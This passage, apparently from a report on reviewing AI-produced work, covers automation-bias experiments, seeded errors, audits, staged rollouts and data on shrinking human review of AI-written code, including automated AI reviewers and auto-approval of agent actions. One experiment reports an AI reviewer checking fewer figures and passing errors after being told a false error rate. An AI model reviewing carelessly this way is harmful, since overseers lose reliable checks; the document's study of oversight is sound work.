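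Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They either decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that prompt thought |
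|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because people using the other designs did worse when the AI was right. In those cases, a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they picked the correct ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. In an office, the other designs would be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a correct one.

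People also rated the three designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.64 for immediate suggestions. They tended to resist wrong suggestions better with the designs they liked and trusted less. A manager who chooses a review tool by asking staff which they prefer may therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

The three designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with the designs, up from 2%. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't statistically significant.

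The main drawback for the analyst is the extra time. A 30-second wait before each of 200 figures adds 100 minutes. If she needs ten minutes to find a figure and one minute to check it, extracting all 200 before looking at the AI's answers would take about 33 hours instead of three, and she would have done the task herself.

She can instead make an independent judgement only where it is quick or particularly important. For each company, she might note which Scope 2 method the fund needs before she opens the AI's figure. Hiding the AI's confidence until she has made her judgement also makes sense, because people in a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. For low-stakes items from a reliable AI, she can skip the independent judgement and compare each figure with its source.

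### Tell the reviewer where errors are likely

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes takes little effort, and in some experiments it works. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute asked people to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with a narrow 60-to-40 split between the two colours. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten.

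| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with this information | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 (175 people) | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% | about 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

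The two statements in the first experiment mean the same thing, but only the one about wrong recommendations made a statistically significant difference, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The general warning worked in the second experiment but had no significant effect on these errors in the third, which used the same task. People in the third experiment who worked without AI got only 4% of the ten samples wrong, far fewer than either the warned or the unwarned group with AI.

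The warning did seem to help afterwards. When the AI was switched off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of such samples. Those who had been warned misclassified 15%, and those who had never used the AI misclassified 6%. A firm loses little by warning its reviewers, but it shouldn't count on the warning to raise their detection rate.

None of these warnings told people which samples to look at. More specific information seems to help more reliably. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told participants how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. In experiments with 225 people, covering fake reviews, satellite images and birds, this helped people spot the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate.

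DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Warnings and Endorsements*, studied how people adjust an AI's numerical predictions. An AI is less reliable on cases unlike its training data, so people should adjust those predictions more. But participants who faced a mix of ordinary and unusual cases adjusted both by similar amounts. Their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who faced only one kind. Marking the unusual cases reduced this distance by an average of 35%, marking the ordinary ones by 28%, and marking both by 49%.

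A warning that the AI gets 2% of ordinary reports wrong, but 20% of reports from companies that merged last year, is therefore more useful to the emissions reviewer than a warning that AI can make mistakes. To give her these figures, the firm has to count errors separately for different kinds of report. She should still check some unmarked reports.

### Make it easy and safe to reject

If approving a result takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, reviewers will approve more. People caught fewer wrong figures when Beck and colleagues required them to type the correct figure after rejecting one. Reviewers should be able to reject a result by naming the criterion it fails, and someone else can correct it. To balance the effort, the firm can ask reviewers to note what they checked when they accept a result.

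Making rejection easier will probably also increase the false rejection rate. A second person can limit the wasted work by quickly checking each rejected item before anyone spends four hours redoing it.

Reviewers also need time and authority. If an analyst receives a report on Thursday afternoon and the investment committee meets on Friday morning, she can correct a few typos but can't realistically refuse it. The schedule should leave time for at least one rejection and a second version. A result that nobody has reviewed by the deadline should wait. A manager who wants to use a rejected result should have to record the decision under his name.

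Having to answer for the result can make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people followed an automated aid's mistakes less often when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

### Use a second AI as an aid

A second AI can read every page of a long report and list possible errors for the reviewer to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The trained model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false reports. Those models are now several generations old, and a bug in code is easier to confirm than a weakness in an argument, so a firm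 would have to measure the benefit for its own work.

A second AI is much less useful for catching errors that it shares with the first. Suppose the first AI makes 50 errors and the second would normally catch 60% of them, leaving 20. If 15 of the 50 arise because both AIs misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, the second catches none of those and 21 of the other 35, leaving 29. Krentsel and colleagues give "prioritize VIP traffic" as an example of an ambiguous instruction, because a networking team and a billing team may understand it differently.

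The firm can reduce the overlap by using another company's model and giving it the sources and acceptance criteria but not the first AI's reasoning. Even then, the two models may have learned the same misconception from similar training data. Specific objections ("the passage on page 12 is about a different country") are better than an overall verdict because the reviewer can check them. She should finish her own checks before she reads the critique. Otherwise she may treat every passage without an objection as correct.

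### A review plan for a 40-page literature report

Suppose the fund asks an AI for a 40-page report on whether mandatory reporting leads companies to cut their emissions, and the report cites 120 studies to support 300 statements. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have tested most remedies for over-reliance on AI by having people choose between correct and incorrect answers, and have tested fewer on written work. The plan below therefore applies the findings by analogy, and its numbers are illustrative.

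Before the AI starts, the analyst writes down the question, the years to cover, the kinds of study that count and how the report should treat conflicting results. Along with the report, the AI has to deliver:

- a table with the source, page and exact passage for each of the 300 statements
- a record of its searches
- a list of the studies it excluded, with reasons
- a list of the studies of which it read only the abstract.

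Software then looks up all 120 references in a catalogue and searches the papers for the quoted passages. It also compares the numbers in the summary with those in the body of the report.

The reviewer is a colleague who knows this research. Before she opens the report, she spends two hours on her own search. She notes the studies she expects to find and what she thinks they show, so that she has something to compare with the AI's selection. She then works through the report in this order:

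| What she checks | How much | Time | What causes rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| References and quotations that the software couldn't find | All | 30 minutes | One invented source or quotation |
| Selection of studies | Her own list, the search record and 20 excluded studies | 1.5 hours | A missing study that would change the conclusion |
| Statements on which the conclusions depend | All 25, against the full papers | About 4 hours | One that its source doesn't support, if the conclusion depends on it |
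| Other statements | 40 of 275, chosen at random | 4 hours | Three or more that their sources don't support |
| Summary and conclusions | All | 1 hour | A claim that is stronger than the evidence |

Including her own search, the review takes about 13 hours. Checking the other 235 statements would add more than 23 hours. She does the quickest checks first because they can end the review early. If she finds an invented quotation in the first half hour, she returns the report and saves most of the 13 hours.

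Smaller faults, such as a wrong publication year or a misspelled name, don't require rejection. She can correct them and carry on. If one of the 40 sampled statements goes beyond its source, she corrects it and looks for the cause. If the AI read only the abstract, for example, she also checks the other statements based on abstracts. One failure in 40 suggests about six more among the 235 statements she didn't check, although the true number could be much higher or lower.

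After these checks, she can give the table of statements and the papers to an AI from another company and have it list passages that don't support the statements beside them. This extends the review to statements outside her sample. She checks each objection herself and keeps the results separate from those of the random sample, because the flagged statements aren't typical of the rest.

If she rejects the report, she returns it with the criterion it failed and an example. For the second version, she draws a new random sample, since the AI may have fixed only the statements she marked. The fund should therefore schedule the first version at least a week before it needs the report.

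## Measuring the review and changing the mode

Even a carefully planned review can miss most errors, so a firm that relies on review needs to estimate the detection rate (*d*) from its own reviewers' work.

### Why approval rates aren't enough

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't measure how well she checks. Suppose she approves 980 of 1,000 AI results. If the AI got 20 wrong and she rejected exactly those 20, her review was perfect. If the AI got 150 wrong, she caught at most 20 of them, or 13%. She could also reach 98% approval by rejecting every fiftieth result without reading any.

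A reviewer's rejection rate is more informative when compared with the AI's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. The comparison can reveal a bad review, but matching rates don't show that a review is good. A reviewer who rejects 15% of results when 15% are wrong may be rejecting correct results and approving incorrect ones.

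Frequent corrections don't prove that a review is good either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting them. People may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed much less with the wrong ratings than with the correct ones, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

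*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with AI agents, distinguishes how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect, which is the only one of the three that measures detection.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a mistake that someone deliberately puts into a result to see whether the reviewer finds it. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained seeded errors, and looked at whether the physicians' edits removed them (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

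For the emissions profiles, a colleague could plant one error in each of 30 profiles, keep a list of the errors, and mix these profiles with the rest. If the reviewer finds 21 of the errors, the estimate of *d* is 21/30, or 0.70, the same as in the worked example. With only 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.83. The table shows the results of the cost formulas at both ends of this interval, with all other values unchanged.

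| Detection rate | Review beats human-only work up to a loss of | Review beats AI assistance up to a loss of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | $7,400 | $3,800 |
| 0.70 | $24,000 | $7,900 |
| 0.83 | Any loss | More than $70,000 |

Thirty seeds are therefore too few to settle the choice. If an escaped error costs $20,000, review could be much cheaper or much more expensive than human-only work. At $5,000, review is cheaper than human-only work at both ends of the interval, but it could cost anywhere from $57 more to $147 less per profile than assistance. That result is good enough to justify a trial. For firmer evidence, the fund would need about 120 seeds. If the reviewer still found 70% of them, the low end of the interval would be just above 61%, the detection rate at which review and assistance cost the same.

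The colleague should also include some results she has verified as correct, to measure the false rejection rate (*f*). Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

The estimate also depends on which errors she plants. In the study of teaching videos, experts noticed 29% of the planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, but 55% when it was off by four. People in the emissions experiment caught confused digits far more often than breaches of the rules on what counts. The planted errors should match the mix of errors the AI actually makes, or the fund should calculate a separate rate for each kind.

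Seeded errors can test an AI checker too. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI found 60% of the 90 mistakes researchers had planted in papers. People then examined 316 objections it had raised to 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83%). A firm needs both figures to judge whether such a checker is worth its reviewers' time.

### Why a test session can be misleading

A reviewer who knows she is being tested may find errors she would miss in everyday work, because she expects to find some and may concentrate harder.

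Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how radiologists read the same mammograms when cancer was rare and when it was common. Over nine months, they slipped 50 examinations with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of examinations with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 examinations in one session, where half showed cancer.

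The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the test session. All six readers in the session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The setting changed along with the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But testing the fund's reviewer in a special session could likewise overstate how many errors she catches in everyday work. A measured *d* of 88% would make review look like the cheapest mode for any loss, even if she normally caught only 70% of the errors.

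When problems are rare, people seem to become more reluctant to object, rather than worse at recognising a problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to distinguish targets from other items didn't change significantly (*g* = 0.13). Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in the evidence people needed, so publication bias may have exaggerated that effect.

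The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A review tool that confirms every correct approval could therefore make reviewers less willing to object, although these experiments didn't involve checking documents.

The fund should spread seeded errors through the normal work and keep them infrequent. If it plants an error in one of every 20 profiles, it needs 2,400 profiles to collect 120 results. At 200 profiles a year, that would take 12 years, so the fund will probably have to accept a wide interval or seed errors in individual figures, which are more numerous.

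### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports have planted targets in screeners' everyday work for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately identifies it as a test. At many EU airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

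Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied threat image projection at a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the planted threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay on top of a purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat on loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

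Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. The scores still seem useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more planted threats also do better on a separate certification test. Real detection rates may be far lower, at least in some places. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets, although that figure comes from a different kind of test and can't be compared directly with the 88%.

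Planting targets may also help people find real ones. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. They found more of the Ts when the researchers added displays with known targets and gave feedback on those. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and planting only one of the letters didn't improve detection of the other. A fund that plants only unit errors may therefore train its reviewers to look for unit errors.

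Not every experiment found a real improvement. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many planted targets. In a version with simulated tumours, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with tumours from those without. They advised against a clinical trial. Planted targets made up a large part of the work in both studies, and in Chen and Howe's they raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. A firm that plants targets in only a few results per hundred can expect to measure its reviewers' performance, but not necessarily to improve it.

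### Objections to seeded errors

Unrealistic seeds are a problem outside airports too. The best seeds are probably the AI's own past errors, copied into similar results. But the firm can't plant kinds of error that nobody has found, so even realistic seeds are likely to give too high a detection rate. Audits can uncover some of these kinds, which the firm can then add.

Reviewers may also resent being tested in secret, especially if the results affect their pay. The radiologists in the hospital study had agreed to take part, although they didn't know which cases were planted. A firm can likewise announce that it seeds errors and explain how it will use the results. It should also be careful about ranking people, because if one reviewer finds 21 of 30 seeded errors and another finds 24, the difference could easily be chance. A low detection rate may also be the fault of a manager who allows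 too little time, so it makes sense to check the process first.

The most serious objection to planting errors is that one could go into use. If the reviewer catches 21 of 30, the other nine are among the approved results. Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official interpretation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test for people who approve an AI agent's actions. They see harmless but wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect.

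For a spreadsheet, the colleague can save the original values and have software restore them. The software should hold back the whole batch until it has restored all 30. If the firm can't guarantee this, it should run the test on a copy that nobody will use, even though reviewers may then behave differently. For example, planting errors in live messages to patients would be reckless if a reviewer's click sends them immediately.

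### Comparing two reviewers

When two people check the same results separately, comparing the errors they find can show roughly how many both missed. The method is called capture-recapture and comes from counting animals. Researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections.

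Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a report, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests that she finds about two-thirds of all errors. If her 20 errors are two-thirds of the total, there are 30. The general formula is:

estimated total = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both

If one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the reviewers have found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so an estimated five remain. Someone has to confirm first that everything on the lists is an error, because false alarms would distort the result.

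The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had eight errors in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be about 38, and 10 or 11 errors would still be undetected. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), a software case study, gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer is no more likely to find an error if the other reviewer has found it. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the report also contains 10 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, because neither knows the difference between market-based and location-based Scope 2 emissions. These errors appear on neither list, so the formula still gives 30. The true total is 40, and 15 errors remain instead of the estimated five.

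Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that AI reviewers share blind spots. He planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks mainly the numbers and the other mainly the text, their lists will have few errors in common even if together they found nearly every error. The fund should give both reviewers the same task, ideally choose people with different backgrounds, and treat the estimate as a minimum if they share the same training. Five estimated errors in a 40-page report would be a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of zero wouldn't prove that the report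 has no errors.

### Auditing accepted results

A firm can audit accepted results the same way as automated ones, using a random sample and an auditor who sees neither the AI's answers nor the reviewer's notes. This measures the errors that passed review, which matter most.

If an audit of 300 randomly chosen accepted figures finds no errors, the escaped-error rate (the share of accepted figures that are wrong) is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% were wrong, a sample of that size would be free of errors only about 5% of the time. When an audit finds no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. If the audit of 300 finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

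These limits assume that the auditor finds every error in the sample. If she finds only 70%, a clean audit of 300 figures puts the rate below about 1.4%. A limit of 1% may also be too high, because at $5,000 per error it allows an average loss of $50 per figure.

An audit can also give an estimate of *d* without planted errors. In the worked example, the reviewer correctly rejected 210 of 2,000 profiles and accepted 1,705. If an audit of 100 accepted profiles finds five wrong ones, about 85 of the 1,705 are probably wrong. That would mean she caught 210 of about 295 errors, or about 71%. The errors are real, so nobody has to make them realistic, but five are too few for a precise estimate.

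The main drawback is the time required. Checking 300 figures at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which the fund can spread over several months. Redoing 300 profiles at four hours each would take 1,200 hours, so for long pieces of work the auditor will usually have to check only a few important statements in each.

It helps to record how serious each error is and how long it went unnoticed, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests for AI companies. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot of AI-written clinic notes in which physicians rated each error they found from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. The fund can use such ratings to improve its estimate of the average loss from an escaped error (*L*).

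### A trial before changing the mode

If the fund produces its profiles with AI assistance and wants to try AI-executed work with review, it should first run both modes in parallel on the same companies. An analyst produces each profile with AI assistance, and the fund uses that version. Separately, the AI produces its own version and another person reviews it. An auditor then checks both versions without knowing which is which.

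The auditor has to check work from both the old mode and the new one because the old mode makes errors too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same six cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI. Counting only the AI's omissions would have made the AI look worse relative to the physicians than it was.

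The fund can combine the results by dividing the time saved per profile by the additional errors per profile, a method proposed in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on measuring the time AI saves. Suppose AI execution with human review saves 90 minutes per profile compared with AI assistance, and the audit finds one more wrong profile in 40. The break-even point is 90 / 0.025 = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, per additional error. At $100 an hour, the new mode saves money if an escaped error costs less than $6,000. Two additional errors instead of one would halve that threshold to $3,000, so a sample of 40 profiles can reveal a large problem but is too small to settle a close decision.

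The fund should write down its thresholds before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who has already paid for the AI can find a reason to dismiss three extra errors. The illustrative numbers below are based on a cost of about $5,000 per escaped error.

| Stage | What the AI executes | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | 40 profiles, none of which the fund uses | Review saves at least 90 minutes per profile and lets through at most one more wrong profile than assistance |
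| Limited use | 20% of profiles, only companies with standard reports | The reviewer finds at least 70% of seeded errors, and an audit of 50 accepted profiles finds at most two wrong |
| Wider use | 50% of profiles, including companies that merged | The same conditions, measured separately for merged companies |
| Regular use | All profiles that have passed these tests | None, but seeding and audits continue |

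Passing one stage justifies moving only to the next one. Good results on standard reports don't show that the AI handles mergers well. The fund should also keep some people in practice at producing profiles themselves, in case it has to go back to an earlier stage.

Before the fund drops the review altogether, the auditor has to test the AI's results before anyone corrects them. A clean audit of 300 reviewed figures covers the AI and the reviewer together, so the AI alone may be much worse. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to check for an error, ten minutes to repair one and ten hours to deal with one that escapes. Checking is worthwhile unless the AI error rate (*p*) is below about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this threshold, the auditor would have to check 352 of the AI's drafts and find no errors. Even then, the fund can drop the review only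 if nothing requires a human decision.

### When to return to closer review

The measurements apply only to the AI, the kind of case and the reviewers tested. The fund should decide in advance which events will send the work back to an earlier stage.

An update to the AI model is the most predictable of these, and the tests are still needed when the new version has a similar accuracy score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's results and 29.6% of the other's. Where the provider allows it, the fund can stay on a fixed version of the model until the new one has passed a parallel run.

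Telling reviewers that the new version is better can also do harm. Lijo had an AI review short briefs written by another AI, each with nine figures from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react less strongly than the AI reviewer did, but the fund can avoid the risk by announcing an improvement only after measuring it.

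A change in the cases should have the same effect as a new model. If the fund adds 300 insurers, or a new reporting rule changes what counts as Scope 2, the earlier results don't apply to those profiles. Unchanged profiles can stay in their current mode.

After a serious escaped error, the fund should stop using similar results and check those it has already accepted for the same mistake. If the AI misread one merger, for example, someone should check every company that merged that year. Until the fund knows the cause, a person should review every result of that kind or produce it with AI assistance. The fund should also plant that error in later batches to test whether its reviewers now catch it.

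## How software teams and AI laboratories divide and review work

The fund can decide how many AI-written profiles it orders each week. A software company that gives every developer an AI has less control over how much code needs review, because each developer can produce more for colleagues to check. Developers' tools also record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change, so software provides unusually detailed evidence of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can review it.

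A developer usually proposes a change to shared code in a pull request. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it. Someone then merges the change, adding it to the shared code. If the change causes trouble later, a developer can revert (undo) it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

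The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These figures cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, and include unmerged pull requests. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, increased by a factor of 2.31.

AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Output rose by roughly 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as the developer used it more. But developers chose when to start, and two alternative methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5%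 level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Bug fixes increased faster than new features. The data can't show whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is about $19 per pull request, the price of 11 minutes of work at $100 an hour, so people's time remains the larger cost.

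More pull requests don't necessarily give users more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity much more than it increased releases, the finished versions that developers publish. This may be because a release also requires review, testing and decisions about what to include, which AI may not have sped up as much.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, which were also longer.

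| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People still reviewed more code in total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, so the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

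The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number of changes approved without comment. A reviewer with this pattern may well be reading each change less closely, although a good change may need no comment even after a careful reading.

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Some of that time may have been spent waiting rather than reading.

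The number of review rounds was about the same for AI-generated and human-written code. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Neither result suggests that AI-generated code is quicker to review.

A pull request without a colleague's review may still be AI-executed work with human review, because the developer who asked the AI for the code may have checked it before proposing it. But the company lost a second reader who hadn't written the instruction. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review. If the developer hadn't read the code either, it went into use without any human check.

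### What flat merge and revert rates show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it declined from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. A manager might conclude that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

The merge rate is a kind of approval rate, so it can't show how many errors the reviewers found. It is even less informative when the company has changed who approves the work. If an AI reviewer approves nearly everything, the merge rate stays high regardless of what is in the code.

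Reverts are somewhat more informative because they happen after someone has noticed a problem. But they don't capture faults that nobody has noticed or that developers fix with a new change. The share of pull requests that are reverts can also fall while the number of reverts rises. With heavy AI use, reverts per developer increased by 40% and all pull requests per developer by 80%. If there had been 20 reverts among 1,000 pull requests before, there would now be 28 among 1,800, and the share would have fallen from 2% to about 1.6%.

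He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the 14 days after an AI-authored change. The developer responsible for the change was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. This is weak evidence because the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files, and another developer might have made the fix.

Review could also get worse without changing the revert rate if the AI improves at the same time. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 40%. In both cases, 3% of all changes contain an error that escapes review, but the company would now depend much more on the AI being right.

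The results count against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out an increase in security faults, service failures or hard-to-maintain code, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The company could learn more by auditing a random sample of merged changes that no colleague had reviewed and comparing their error rate with that of human-reviewed changes.

This company is also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. He and his colleagues recommend that companies pair any output target with targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitoring which code people no longer read.

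### Who reviews AI-written code in public projects

Human review of AI-written code varies a lot between projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. For those with detectable AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

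Weighting the results by contributor eliminated that gap, so a small number of people who submit many AI-written changes may account for much of it. The paper calls some contributors "fleet operators", presumably because they run many AI agents at once. The review rate for their work fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so it already got less review before they had these agents.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found much less review in a broader collection of projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Most AI-generated pull requests there received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. When people took part, they often told the agent what to do next instead of assessing the code independently, so a count of human comments would overstate how much checking people did.

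Developers who don't know a project well are less likely to notice what AI got wrong, so they need review most, but they may get less of it when they use AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects and found that 67.5% of the pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved AI-assisted work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from contributors with little ownership than when it came from core members. The pattern was the opposite for work without AI. These differences may reflect how difficult the changes were.

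### Human review as a bottleneck at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

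It relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part becomes faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Here *s* is the share of the original time that goes to the part being sped up, and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the total falls from ten hours to three, a speed-up of 3.3 times. Even if writing took no time, the two hours of review would limit the speed-up to five times. In GDPval, the time experts needed for review limited the savings in the same way.

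A team can exceed this limit only by reviewing faster or reviewing less. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. The company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai.

That is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer, because all these bugs had escaped the checks in use at the time, but it isn't evidence for removing people. A test on past incidents can't measure how well the AI would catch the bugs that people already catch, or how many false alarms it would raise. Suppose a team makes 100 bugs, people catch 70, and the AI would catch 10 of the other 30. Using both leaves 20 bugs. If the AI caught only a third of the 70, using it alone would leave about 67.

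### From approving each action to supervising a run

An AI agent that writes code takes many small steps, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code users can approve these steps one at a time or approve them all in advance. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users chose it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often.

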